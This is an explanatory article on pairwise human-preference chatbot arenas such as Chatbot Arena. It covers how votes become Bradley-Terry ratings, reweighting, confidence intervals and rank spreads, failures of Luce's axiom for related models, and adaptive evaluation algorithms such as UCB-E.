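# Pairwise human-preference arenas as an evaluation design: what is lost when the evaluator cannot choose the examples

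## What is a preference arena, and who chooses what in it?

A preference arena is a website that ranks AI chatbots by people's votes. A visitor types a request (the prompt), two unnamed chatbots answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The website combines the votes into a public leaderboard. Each chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to a prompt.

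In most other tests of language models, the evaluator (whoever runs the test) writes or collects the questions beforehand. In an arena, the evaluator is the platform, and the public supplies the questions. This affects how many votes a ranking needs and what the ranking measures.

The best-known arena began at the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It became a company called LMArena in 2025 and has traded as Arena since January 2026. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported about 30,000 votes after one month. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported around 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024, with one or two thousand more votes a day. LMArena announced more than 3 million votes in April 2025.

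Text Arena, the main board, had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models on 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 1,527, seven points ahead of the next model. Four days earlier, the board had 9,191,536 votes on 422 models (Arena, 2026), so it was gaining roughly 12,500 votes a day. The site also ranks models that make images, video and web pages, so it is much larger than this one board. In *$100M in eight months*, a June 2026 post, Angelopoulos gave totals of more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, with over 10 million visitors a month.

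Model developers follow Arena's results, and many also pay the company. Its revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026, which Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, attributed to a service that sells AI companies and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with the site's users. Developers also test unreleased models on the site under code names to see how the public responds. Some of Arena's newer boards use more than votes, which makes them a different kind of evaluation from the preference arena described here. Agent Arena, for example, which opened in June 2026, draws on signals such as file downloads and retries while a model carries out a longer task.

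### One battle, from prompt to reveal

Suppose a tenant wants help writing a letter to get a deposit back. The following steps come from Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a help page from November 2026, with some details from Chiang and colleagues.

A tenant opens the arena's chat page and types, "Write a firm but polite letter asking my landlord to return my deposit." The platform draws two models from its pool, sends both the same prompt, and shows their letters side by side without naming the models. If one letter is clearly better, the tenant votes for it. If neither stands out, the tenant can continue with the same two models, perhaps asking both for a shorter version. The interface that Chiang and colleagues described also had buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". Most people decided quickly. Conversations in the January 2024 data averaged 1.3 turns.

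Once the tenant votes, the site reveals which models wrote the letters. It then draws a new pair of models for the next prompt, even in the same chat, as Arena's *FAQ* explains. A battle consists of one prompt, two anonymous models' answers and one vote.

Arena counts only votes cast before the models' names appear. Chiang and colleagues also used a keyword filter to remove conversations that mentioned a model or its maker, since a chatbot that gives its name is no longer anonymous. Voting is also voluntary, so a tenant who copies the better letter and closes the page leaves no vote. In its post *hello from lmarena*, LMArena told users that there was no pressure to vote when unsure and no payment for voting.

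### A fixed benchmark as a table of scores

The usual alternative is easiest to picture as a table. Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, work with a score matrix, which has one row per model, one column per example, and a score between 0 and 1 in each cell. If f_i is the i-th model, x_j the j-th example and s the scoring rule, the cell holds

S_ij = s(f_i(x_j)),

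and the model's overall result is the average of its row across all n examples:

μ_i = (1/n) Σ_j S_ij.

The best model is the one with the largest μ_i. The matrix is fixed when the evaluator chooses both the models and the examples before starting. Here is a small matrix with invented scores.

| | Arithmetic problem | Translation | Legal summary | Bug fix | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
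| Model B | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.625 |
| Model C | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.225 |

The evaluator can fill these twelve cells in any order and can leave some empty. After the first two columns, Model C trails badly. Someone who only wants to know the winner could stop testing C and spend the four remaining measurements on A and B. Using the results so far to decide what to measure next is called adaptive allocation. The evaluator might also notice that the arithmetic problem doesn't distinguish A from B, while the bug fix separates them completely, and look for more examples like the bug fix. Real matrices are big enough for such savings to matter. Zhou and colleagues used one from the AlpacaEval benchmark with 154 models and 805 examples, or 123,970 cells.

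With a full table, every model also answers the same questions, so no model can come out ahead because it happened to get easier ones.

Now put the same three models in an arena. Three users arrive with three prompts.

| | Letter to a landlord | Joke in Portuguese | Broken spreadsheet formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | preferred | (not shown) | rejected |
| Model B | rejected | preferred | (not shown) |
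| Model C | (not shown) | rejected | preferred |

Each user has added a column, and the platform has filled two cells in it. The cells record which answer won but contain no scores. The votes also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Perhaps C is good with spreadsheets, or the third user has unusual taste. With a fixed benchmark, the evaluator would settle this by giving Model B the spreadsheet question too, or by asking several people to judge the same answers. In the arena, the third user leaves after voting, and neither check is made. On Text Arena, each column has 427 cells, one per model, and a battle still fills only two.

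### Who makes each choice

Anyone designing an evaluation must decide which examples to use, which models to compare, who judges the answers, how many judgments each example gets, and when to stop. The next table compares four designs. In a "curated human study", people judge answers to questions that the researchers selected. The last column is Arena's Side by Side mode, where users choose the two models.

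| Choice | Fixed benchmark | Curated human study | Arena, battle mode | Arena, user-picked models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Evaluator | Evaluator | User | User |
| Models compared on an example | Evaluator | Evaluator | Platform draws the pair | User |
| Judge | Evaluator picks an answer key, a program, a model or people | Evaluator recruits people | The user who wrote the prompt | The user who wrote the prompt |
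| Judgments per example | Evaluator | Evaluator | Normally one, if the user votes | Normally one, if the user votes |
| When to stop | Evaluator | Evaluator | User ends the battle; platform decides when a model has enough votes | User; the votes do not enter the ranking |

MT-bench, an example of the second column, shows that researchers can collect human preferences and still choose the questions. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 multi-turn questions themselves, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. They then collected about 3,000 expert votes on models' answers, or nearly 40 per question. An arena differs from MT-bench in who writes the prompts and who turns up to judge the answers.

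In battle mode, the user chooses the prompt and the platform draws the pair of models (second row). People often assume that users choose the models too, because users do so much else in an arena and because the same website lets them pick models in two other modes. Side by Side shows two named models and takes votes, but Arena keeps those votes out of the public ranking. Direct mode is an ordinary chat with one chosen model and has no vote.

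The only choice the platform keeps is which models appear in a battle, and it draws them at random, though not always with equal probability. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, requires every battle to include at least one publicly available model and at least a fifth of battles to be between public models only. Within those limits, a public model's chance of selection is "typically uniform", but it is higher for new models and those near the top. LMArena said the extra exposure helps it collect data on new models sooner and lets visitors see the systems they came for.

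More parties control when a test stops than the table can show. Arena lists a model only after its rating stabilises, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more. Under Arena's rules, no one may pause or end the test of a public model once it has begun, but the developer of an unreleased model may withdraw it partway through.

Arena also uses a hybrid of direct chat and battle. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that Arena had been turning 10% of direct chats into battles between two randomly drawn models, and that the votes would count from 12 May 2026. In these battles, a user who had chosen one model to talk to judges a pair that the platform chose. Arena found that they bring longer and harder prompts, with more coding, and include earlier conversation. Counting them therefore changed the prompt distribution, which is how often each kind of prompt occurs among those that users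 send. A platform that writes no prompts can still influence the mix by deciding where on its site to collect votes. This gives it only rough control, since Arena can let in more coding conversations but cannot ask for a particular coding question.

### Why arenas let users write the prompts

The arena's founders deliberately gave up choosing the examples. Chiang and colleagues sorted benchmarks by whether the questions are static or live, and whether scoring uses a known right answer or human preference. Most benchmarks had static questions with right answers, largely because these are cheap and easy to repeat. Chiang and colleagues argued that closed questions miss the flexible, back-and-forth way people use chatbots, and that many complex tasks have no definitive right answer. They also objected that static test sets are open to contamination, meaning that once the questions are on the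 internet, they can end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memory.

These complaints do not all have the same remedy. If questions lack right answers, human judges can help without any change to who writes the questions. Zheng and colleagues argued this point using LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, which is LLaMA-13B with further training on conversations. The original LLaMA models did respectably on conventional benchmarks, but people often preferred other models' answers to open-ended questions. MT-bench, which was built to detect that kind of difference, used a fixed set of questions.

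A better argument for live prompts is that they reduce contamination. LMArena said around 70% of each month's prompts were fresh and concluded that no model could predict what it would face. The figure supports only a weaker conclusion, since about 30% of prompts were not fresh. LMArena also shares some of its data with model developers to help them improve their models. A developer with that data cannot memorise next month's prompts but can still gain an advantage by learning what kinds of things the site's users ask for.

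An evaluation can also use fresh questions without letting users choose them. Chiang and colleagues themselves mention live benchmarks that take new questions from annual exams or from weekly programming contests such as Codeforces, where an evaluator can still decide which questions to include. Users' own prompts add evidence of what people ask when nobody sets them a task, at least among those who visit the site. For example, no evaluator set the mix of languages in the January 2024 data, in which 77% of conversations were in English, 5% were in Chinese, and the rest were in more than a hundred other languages.

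The person voting also knows what the prompt was for. Our tenant can tell whether a letter suits this landlord, while a paid rater who reads the same request without that context may not. Practical reasons may have mattered as much as the principles. Chiang and colleagues expected the freedom to type anything to attract people, particularly when the service was free. Visitors get to use good chatbots and leave votes in return. A site that assigned each visitor a question would probably have had to pay for votes, and would not have collected nine million of them on one board.

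### The limitation that Zhou and colleagues left open

Giving up the choice of examples limits how an evaluator can make an arena more efficient. Zhou and colleagues designed two adaptive algorithms for finding the best model with few measurements. UCB-E repeatedly picks the model whose true average could still plausibly be the highest and tests it on a random new example. UCB-E-LRF also picks the example, based on where the model's score is hardest to predict from the scores already collected. Both algorithms need a fixed matrix of models and examples in which the evaluator can fill any empty cell.

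Zhou and colleagues wrote that this assumption fails in Chatbot Arena, where an evaluator can "only select a pair of models to compare for a user-specified example". They left finding the best model efficiently under that restriction to future work.

In an arena, UCB-E-LRF cannot seek out informative examples, because the next example is whatever the next user types. That alone would not stop UCB-E, which picks examples at random. But UCB-E tests one model at a time and averages the scores, whereas a battle needs two models and returns only a preference between them. The platform therefore never observes the average score μ_i, on which both algorithms depend. It has to work with relative strengths instead, usually by fitting a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a single strength.

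Zhou and colleagues listed a matrix that grows over time as a separate difficulty, and Arena's matrix does grow. Text Arena gained five rows in the four days to 22 November 2026, and every prompt adds a column. Arena also ranks every model on the board, whereas Zhou and colleagues designed their algorithms to find a single winner and expected smaller savings for longer rankings.

The platform still chooses which two models to compare, and Chiang and colleagues built their statistics around that choice. At each step t, the platform picks a pair of models, A_t, and observes a person's response, H_t. The notation has no symbol for the prompt, so the user's question is part of the random variation in H_t, along with the user's taste and the particular answers the models happened to generate.

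## How do votes become a ranking, and what does the ranking estimate?

Each battle leaves the platform with the names of two models and the result of one vote. To turn millions of these records into a single list, Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model, in which a chatbot's chance of winning depends only on the difference between its strength and its opponent's. If model i has strength ξ_i and model j has strength ξ_j, then

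P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_i − ξ_j)).

Equal strengths give each model a 50% chance. Adding the same amount to every strength changes no prediction, so only the differences mean anything.

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. Chatbot Arena began with Elo, a related system from chess that adjusts two players' ratings after each game. Under Elo, recent games count for more, and the same votes in a different order produce different ratings. That suits chess players, who improve and decline, but a chatbot that stays the same between battles has one strength to estimate, and every vote is equally relevant to it. In December 2023, with over 130,000 votes, Chiang and colleagues switched to fitting all the votes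 together with Bradley-Terry and reported much more stable ratings.

### From a score gap to a win probability

Arena publishes strengths on a scale that looks like chess ratings. It multiplies each strength by about 173.7 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10) and adds a constant, so that a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. On this scale

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

| Gap in Arena score | Chance that the higher model wins |
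|---|---|
| 7 points | 51.0% |
| 20 points | 52.9% |
| 50 points | 57.1% |
| 100 points | 64.0% |
| 200 points | 76.0% |
| 400 points | 90.9% |

Gemini 4 Carbon's seven-point lead in November 2026 therefore predicted about 51 wins in 100 battles against the runner-up.

Ties complicate this reading because Bradley-Terry models only wins and losses. Ameli and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena counted each tie as half a win and half a loss. Suppose a model wins 40 battles, loses 25 and ties 35. Counting ties as halves gives it 57.5%, or a lead of 53 points. Dropping the ties gives it 61.5% (40 wins out of 65), or a lead of 82 points. When voters often declare ties, the percentage in the table is closer to an average result than to the chance of an outright win.

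### Fitting three models by hand

Here are 90 invented votes on three models.

| Pair | Result | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A 20, B 10 | 2 to 1 |
| B against C | B 20, C 10 | 2 to 1 |
| A against C | A 24, C 6 | 4 to 1 |

If C's strength is set to zero, B's strength is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.693, because B beats C at odds of 2 to 1. A beats B at the same odds, so A's strength is another 0.693 higher, at 1.386. These two strengths imply that A beats C at odds of 2 × 2 = 4 to 1, which is the result in the last row. On Arena's scale, A leads B by 120 points and B leads C by 120.

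Real votes are rarely this consistent. Suppose A and C had split their 30 battles 15 to 15. Their results against B would still imply odds of 4 to 1, but their direct result would be even. No set of strengths reproduces all three rows, so the fit uses the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. With those strengths, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

A now has 20 + 15 = 35 wins. A's record against B matches B's record against C, so A's lead over B must equal B's lead over C. If each lead is d, A's predicted wins are 30 × P(gap d) + 30 × P(gap 2d), which must equal 35. A d of 0.2 gives 34.5 wins and a d of 0.25 gives 35.5, so the fitted d is 0.225, or 39 points.

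The fitted model predicts that A will win 16.7 of its 30 battles with B and 18.3 of its 30 with C, but A actually won 20 and 15. The predictions match every model's total wins even though they are wrong for every pair. With 30 votes per pair, the mismatch could be due to chance. If it remained after a million votes, the assumption that each model has a single strength would be false.

### The estimand, and the prompts inside it

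An estimand is the quantity that someone is trying to estimate, as opposed to the estimate they get from a limited number of votes. Chiang and colleagues define one for the arena. Let A be a pair of models, let H be 1 if the user prefers the first model in the pair and 0 otherwise, and let P be the joint distribution of pairs and votes. The true strengths are

s(P) = argmin_ξ E_(A,H)~P [ ℓ(H, p_ξ(A)) ],

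where p_ξ(A) is the Bradley-Terry chance that the first model wins, and

ℓ(h, p) = −h log p − (1 − h) log(1 − p).

The function ℓ is the cross-entropy, a penalty for bad forecasts. A forecast of 90% receives a penalty of 0.11 if the favourite wins and 2.30 if it loses. The true strengths are defined as those whose forecasts have the lowest average penalty. This definition applies even when the Bradley-Terry model is false, because some set of strengths will still fit better than the rest.

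By default, Chiang and colleagues give every pair of models the same weight in the average. The 427 models on Text Arena form 90,951 pairs, and a pair of obscure models counts as much as the top two.

The prompts have weights too, though the formula has no symbol for them. For any pair a, the win rate θ(a) is an average over everything users typed:

θ(a) = Σ_x q(x) θ(a, x).

Here q(x) is the share of votes that come with prompt x, and θ(a, x) is the chance that a user who sent x prefers the first model. The average penalty depends on the votes only through θ(a), so the prompt distribution q affects every model's strength on the leaderboard.

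A model's lead can depend heavily on the mix of prompts. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with another model as judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on Python game programming but only 53.3% on movie recommendations. If users sent these two kinds of prompt equally often, GPT-4 would win 75% of battles and lead by 191 rating points. If only one prompt in ten were about programming, it would win 57.6% and lead by 54 points.

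So the platform sets the weights on pairs, but its users set the weights on prompts.

### Correcting for pairs that appear too often

An arena doesn't draw every pair equally often. Suppose that in 1,000 battles the platform draws A against B with probability 0.8, and the other two pairs with probability 0.1 each. An unweighted fit would depend mostly on the 800 battles between A and B. To weight the pairs equally, Chiang and colleagues divide each vote's penalty by the probability of drawing its pair, a method called inverse-probability weighting. Votes on A against B get a weight of 1.25 and the others a weight of 10, so each pair's votes have a total weight of 1,000.

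The correction lets a few unusual votes move the scores further, because one vote on a rare pair now counts as much as eight on the common pair. In July 2025, Arena introduced an improved reweighting scheme that counts battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear. It observed wider confidence intervals and expected more ties in the ranking.

Arena's April 2026 policy states that the scores "remain unbiased" under any sampling probabilities because Arena reweights the votes. Reweighting does correct the bias from sampling some pairs more often than others, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing. If Arena retires a model before a newer one arrives, users never compare the two, and there are no votes to reweight. Arena then has to estimate their odds from shared opponents or a longer chain of opponents, which is reliable only to the extent that the Bradley-Terry assumption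 holds. Reweighting pairs also doesn't change the mix of prompts that users submit.

LMArena published the code behind its leaderboards as Arena-Rank, a free Python package under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can inspect the method. The package reads a table with two model names and a winner in each row, fits the strengths, and returns scores with confidence intervals. It includes the reweighting and runs more than 30 times faster than the code it replaced, partly because it calculates the intervals from a formula instead of refitting the model to many resampled sets of votes. Outsiders still can't recompute the live leaderboard exactly, because Arena releases only a fraction of its votes.

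The package can also add terms to the basic model, and Arena uses such terms to adjust for style. In May 2026, Arena added two more terms for battles that begin inside a direct chat. One accounts for an advantage for the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage for models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

### Confidence intervals and rank spread

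A different sample of votes would have produced slightly different scores, and a confidence interval describes how different. The textbook formula for its width assumes that Bradley-Terry is true. Chiang and colleagues preferred "sandwich" intervals, which don't need that assumption. The name comes from the shape of the formula,

V = K⁻¹ G K⁻¹.

K measures how sharply the average penalty rises as the strengths move away from their best values. G measures how much individual votes pull the strengths in different directions. The textbook formula assumes G equals K, while the sandwich formula estimates G from the votes.

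Chiang and colleagues tested the intervals on simulated votes, where they knew the true strengths. The intervals contained the true strengths about as often as they should, whatever the number of models. But the simulated votes came from a Bradley-Terry model, and the sandwich method is meant for votes that don't follow that model. Mathematical theory covers that case. With enough votes, the intervals contain the best-fitting strengths as often as they should, even if those strengths don't describe any pair exactly. More votes narrow the intervals but don't fix the mismatch between the model and the votes.

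Arena turns these intervals into ranks. Arena gives each model a raw rank, which is its place when the board sorts models by score, and a rank spread, which runs from the best to the worst place compatible with the intervals:

- best rank = 1 + the number of models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit;
- worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit.

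The documentation for LMArena's *Arena-Rank* lists scores with intervals for ten leading models, based on votes released in July 2025. The rank spreads below are calculated from those ten intervals alone.

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,124 | 1,118 to 1,131 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro preview (March) | 1,098 | 1,082 to 1,114 | 2 | 2 to 6 |
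| Grok 4 | 1,093 | 1,078 to 1,108 | 3 | 2 to 8 |
| o3 | 1,079 | 1,073 to 1,086 | 4 | 2 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,061 | 1,055 to 1,067 | 10 | 6 to 10 |

These votes don't settle whether o3 is fourth. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval lies wholly above o3's and only Gemini 2.5 Flash's lies wholly below, so o3 could rank anywhere from second to ninth.

The spreads may even be too narrow. Each interval in the example has a 95% chance of covering its own model's true score, but the chance that all ten do so is lower. A model's rank depends on every model's score, so Chiang and colleagues say that ranks technically require wider intervals that cover all the scores together.

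### When one strength per model is not enough

If Bradley-Terry holds, the weights on pairs affect only the precision of the scores, because any mix of pairs that links all the models gives the same strengths with enough votes. If it doesn't hold, the strengths themselves depend partly on the weights.

Suppose users compare a developer's new model, its old model and a rival, again with invented numbers. They prefer New to Old 55% of the time, New to Rival 60% and Old to Rival 65%. Perhaps New is slightly more polished than Old but has lost a quirk that people liked when they compared Old with a less similar model. New beats both of the others head to head, so there is no cycle.

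The direct votes put New ahead of Old. The results against Rival imply the reverse, with Old beating New about 55% of the time. The fit has to compromise between them:

| Weights on the pairs | New | Old | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three equal | 95 | 83 | 0 |
| Five times as much on each pair with Rival | 81 | 97 | 0 |

Old overtakes New, though no user has changed their mind. A platform could cause this by drawing the pairs with Rival more often and not reweighting, or by choosing those weights deliberately.

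Equal weights don't remove the problem, because the result then depends on which models are on the board. When every pair counts equally, Bradley-Terry ranks models in order of their average win rate against all opponents. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) connects this to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores candidates by how many others each voter ranks below them. If two more rivals that perform exactly like the first are added, New's average win rate is 58.75% and Old's is 60%, so Old leads under equal weights too.

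Fleisig and colleagues looked for this effect in about 100,000 public Arena votes on 55 models. They removed one family of models at a time, such as all the Claude models, and checked whether the remaining models kept their order. Including or excluding a family moved some of the others by up to four places. Removing the same number of random battles also moved models, so part of the effect was noise. But for the ChatGPT, LLaMA and Command-R families, the boosts to other models were larger than random removals could produce. The live text board has far more votes and should be less noisy, but a model's rank would still depend on which other models are listed.

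Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, found direct evidence that Arena's votes depart from Bradley-Terry. If Bradley-Terry were true, extra information would not improve its predictions, but it did improve them on Arena votes for 129 models (p = 0.001). They also rejected Bradley-Terry for chess, tennis, Go and four other games.

But a model can be rejected on a very large dataset and still be useful. Tang and colleagues also compared methods by how well they predicted the next vote. On the Arena data, simple Elo had an average loss of 0.6607, slightly better than the 0.6619 for a method that estimates every pair's win rate separately and can therefore represent any pattern of win rates. They still warn against trusting Elo blindly, because under arbitrary matchmaking it can fail to produce a consistent order even when there are no cycles.

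### Where Luce's axiom fails in Chatbot Arena

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found a specific pattern in these departures. It started from Luce's choice axiom (1959), which holds that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. For votes between two answers, the axiom implies the rule from the hand-worked example: if A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A must beat C at 4 to 1.

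Economists have long expected this rule to fail for options that are nearly alike. A listener choosing between two recordings of the same piece compares the few details that differ, and the better recording wins more often than expected from its general appeal. When the recordings are of different pieces, the choice depends more on taste. Some language models are also nearly alike, such as dated versions of one model or large and small models from the same generation.

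Bakshi and colleagues added a multiplier, k, to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the log-odds of i beating j become k(ξ_i − ξ_j). They set k to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for three kinds of related models. If k is above 1, votes between related models are more lopsided than their scores imply. At k = 1.37, a predicted win probability of 55% becomes 57%, and one of 70% becomes 76%.

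The main dataset had 1.8 million votes on 129 models, from April 2023 to August 2024. Dropping ties, and then model pairs with fewer than 50 remaining votes, left 1.14 million votes on 2,650 pairs. A 2025 release had about a thirteenth as many votes.

| Relation between the two models | k, 2023–24 votes (95% interval) | k with ties as half wins | k, 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.19 | 1.24 |
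| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Same lab, different generation | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.06 | 1.17 |

Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B show the effect. Their results against other models implied that the 70B model would win 60.3% of the time, but it won 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive battles.

The overall test of Bradley-Terry gave a likelihood-ratio statistic of 177.6 on three degrees of freedom. If the model were correct, the statistic would usually be below 8. Votes varied more than the model allows, and adjusting for that reduced the statistic to 104, still far above what the model predicts. Bradley-Terry was also rejected on the 2025 votes, with a p-value of 0.004 before the same adjustment and 0.008 after it.

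Bakshi and colleagues repeated the comparison without fitting scores. For each pair, they compared the direct log-odds with the log-odds implied by the two models' results against shared opponents. Among unrelated models, the direct log-odds rose almost one-for-one with the implied log-odds, with a slope of 0.99. The slope was 1.28 for versions of the same model, 1.23 for different sizes of the same model, and 1.10 for other models from the same lab.

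The effect also held with separate scores for each week, with reweighted prompts, and when only English or only code was included. It depends most on how ties are counted. Related versions tie more often than unrelated models (44% of votes against 35%), and counting ties as half wins moves the result closer to even. Arena counts ties this way, so the column with half wins is the better guide to its published scores.

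The effect on the overall ranking is small. When Bakshi and colleagues refitted the older votes with a correction for relatives, no model moved by more than 8 points and no pair of siblings swapped places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so battles between siblings had little influence on the scores. The pattern is also milder than in the invented example with New, Old and Rival, because a multiplier widens the gap between two siblings without reversing it.

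The consequences are larger for a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. When Bakshi and colleagues checked the ordinary scores against votes held back from the fit, the predicted log-odds between related models were about 9% too close to even. In simulations, estimates based on votes against other opponents stayed about 2.5 percentage points off, regardless of the number of votes. About 260 direct votes between the two versions brought the typical error down to 3 points, and more would keep reducing it. To answer the developer's question, the platform has to show users the two versions together.

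It isn't clear from the votes why siblings behave this way. Similarity in the wording and formatting of two models' answers predicted the effect better than similarity in meaning. Another possible explanation is that siblings do well and badly on the same prompts, and the pattern comes from averaging votes across different prompts. Bakshi and colleagues sorted prompts into 20 topics and gave each model a separate score for each topic. The effect remained, but a topic such as coding still contains many different requests. To separate the explanations properly, they needed several judgments of the same answers, and an arena normally collects one.

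They therefore ran a separate experiment in which they controlled the examples and could test Luce's axiom itself. Eight models answered 200 English prompts from Arena, and four language models acted as judges, choosing between two or three answers at a time. Under the axiom, if a near-copy of one model is added to a choice between that model and an outsider, it should take votes from both in proportion to their existing shares. When they pooled the prompts, the near-copy took votes mostly from the original model, and the outsider's odds against the original rose by about 10% compared with adding an unrelated model. When they compared choices within the same prompt, the average rise was only about 3%, with an interval that included zero, although two of the four judges still showed a clear effect. Some of the axiom's apparent failure may therefore come from averaging over prompts.

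## How much does an evaluator save by choosing the examples?

Bakshi and colleagues could run their last experiment because they had a list of 200 prompts and could send each one to any model. This control also lets an evaluator take fewer measurements, by skipping combinations of prompt and model that would add little information.

The saving comes from choosing which model to test next and which example to test it on. In the experiments described below, choosing the model accounts for most of the saving. Choosing the example helps mainly when the best models are closely matched.

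### UCB-E chooses the model

UCB-E is a bandit algorithm, which means that it repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the outcome of each pick. Here the options are models. In the version that Zhou and colleagues use, the algorithm calculates an upper confidence bound for each model:

B_i = (average score of model i so far) + √(a / n_i).

In this formula, n_i is the number of examples that model i has answered, and a controls how much the algorithm explores. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, and it shrinks as the model answers more examples. At each step, UCB-E picks the model with the highest bound and tests it on a random example it has not yet answered. When the budget runs out, UCB-E returns the model with the highest average.

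Here is one round for the three invented models from the earlier score matrix. Each has answered the arithmetic problem and the translation, and a = 1, as in the experiments.

| Model | Scores so far | Average | Bonus, √(1/2) | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 1.61 |
| B | 1.0, 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.51 |
| C | 0.0, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.96 |

Some bounds exceed 1, the highest possible score, but this doesn't matter because UCB-E uses only their order. It tests Model A next. Suppose it randomly draws the legal summary, on which A scores 0.6. A's average falls to 0.80 and its bonus to 0.58, so its bound is 1.38. Model B now has the highest bound, so it gets the next test. With a budget of ten of the twelve cells, all four remaining tests go to A and B whichever examples are drawn, because Model C never has the highest bound.

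In a larger table, a model whose true average is 0.2 below the best needs roughly 25 tests before UCB-E drops it, because √(1/25) = 0.2. A model only 0.05 behind needs about 400. Close rivals therefore use up most of the budget. Zhou and colleagues measure the difficulty of a table by adding up the inverse squares of the gaps:

H₁ = Σ 1 / (μ* − μ_i)²,

where μ* is the best model's average and the sum runs over all the others. A rival 0.1 behind adds 100 to H₁, and a rival 0.01 behind adds 10,000.

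UCB-E also comes with a mathematical guarantee. With m models, a budget of T cells and a suitable value of a, it names the best model with a probability of at least

1 − 2Tm exp(−(T − m) / (18H₁)).

The chance of a mistake therefore falls exponentially once the budget T is large compared with H₁. But the formula is very cautious. For the AlpacaEval table, where H₁ is 966, it gives a negative number even if T covers every cell, so the case for using the algorithm on tables of this size rests on experiments.

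### UCB-E-LRF also chooses the example

UCB-E does not use one model's scores to estimate another's, so it ignores patterns in real score tables. For example, when one strong model gets a question wrong, others often do too.

UCB-E-LRF uses these patterns to predict the empty cells. LRF stands for low-rank factorization, which describes a large table with a few numbers for each row and column. Zhou and colleagues recommend one number per model and one per example, and they predict a cell by multiplying the two. Suppose Model A scores 0.9 on one example and 0.6 on another, while Model B scores 0.6 on the first. A's score on the second example is two-thirds of its score on the first, so B's predicted score on the second is two-thirds of 0.6, or 0.4.

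If a table followed this pattern exactly, m + n − 1 well-placed scores would determine all m × n cells. For AlpacaEval, that would be 958 scores instead of 123,970. Real tables follow it only approximately, so the algorithm also needs to know which predictions to distrust. It works as follows:

1. Measure 5% of the cells at random.
2. Fit the factorization 64 times, leaving out a different random part of the measured scores each time. The average of the 64 predictions fills each empty cell, and their standard deviation shows how uncertain the prediction is.
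3. For each model, average the measured and predicted scores across the whole row and add a bonus for the uncertainty in that row. Pick the model with the highest total.
4. Among that model's empty cells, measure the one with the most uncertain prediction.
5. Refit and repeat until the budget runs out.

The algorithm gives priority to cells where the 64 fits differ most. It measures a cell soon if their predictions range from 0.1 to 0.9, but puts it off if they all fall between 0.48 and 0.52. Zhou and colleagues measured 32 cells at a time because refitting after every score took too long.

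### Results on six score matrices

Zhou and colleagues had the complete tables, so they could hide every cell until an algorithm selected it. They repeated each test 50 times with different random draws. Two of the tables compared different instructions given to a single model, since developers often need to find the best wording, and two others compared combinations of models and settings.

| Table | Competitors | Examples | H₁ |
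|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 154 models | 805 | 966 |
| AlpacaEval without GPT-4 Turbo | 153 models | 805 | 4,462 |
| PIQA, models and settings | 103 | 1,000 | 10,273 |
| GSM8K, models and settings | 122 | 1,000 | 20,562 |
| PIQA, instructions | 177 | 1,546 | 66,284 |
| GSM8K, instructions | 205 | 784 | 107,445 |

GSM8K consists of school math problems, and PIQA of questions about everyday physical common sense. GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers in AlpacaEval and was also the clear winner, so Zhou and colleagues made a second, harder version without it as a competitor.

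On that second version, both algorithms found the best model every time after measuring 8% of the cells, while three methods that did not adapt to the results needed 80–90%. Across their experiments, Zhou and colleagues report needing 5–15% of the usual resources, though individual tables ranged from just under 5% for the easiest to more than 20% for the hardest. The saving is worthwhile because a full evaluation of the 153 AlpacaEval models cost almost $800, and UCB-E itself took only 2.4 seconds to run.

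These results count a winner as correct if its score is within a small margin of the true best model's, or if a statistical test can't separate the two. That is reasonable for someone who wants a good model to use, but less useful for a leaderboard that has to rank nearly equal models.

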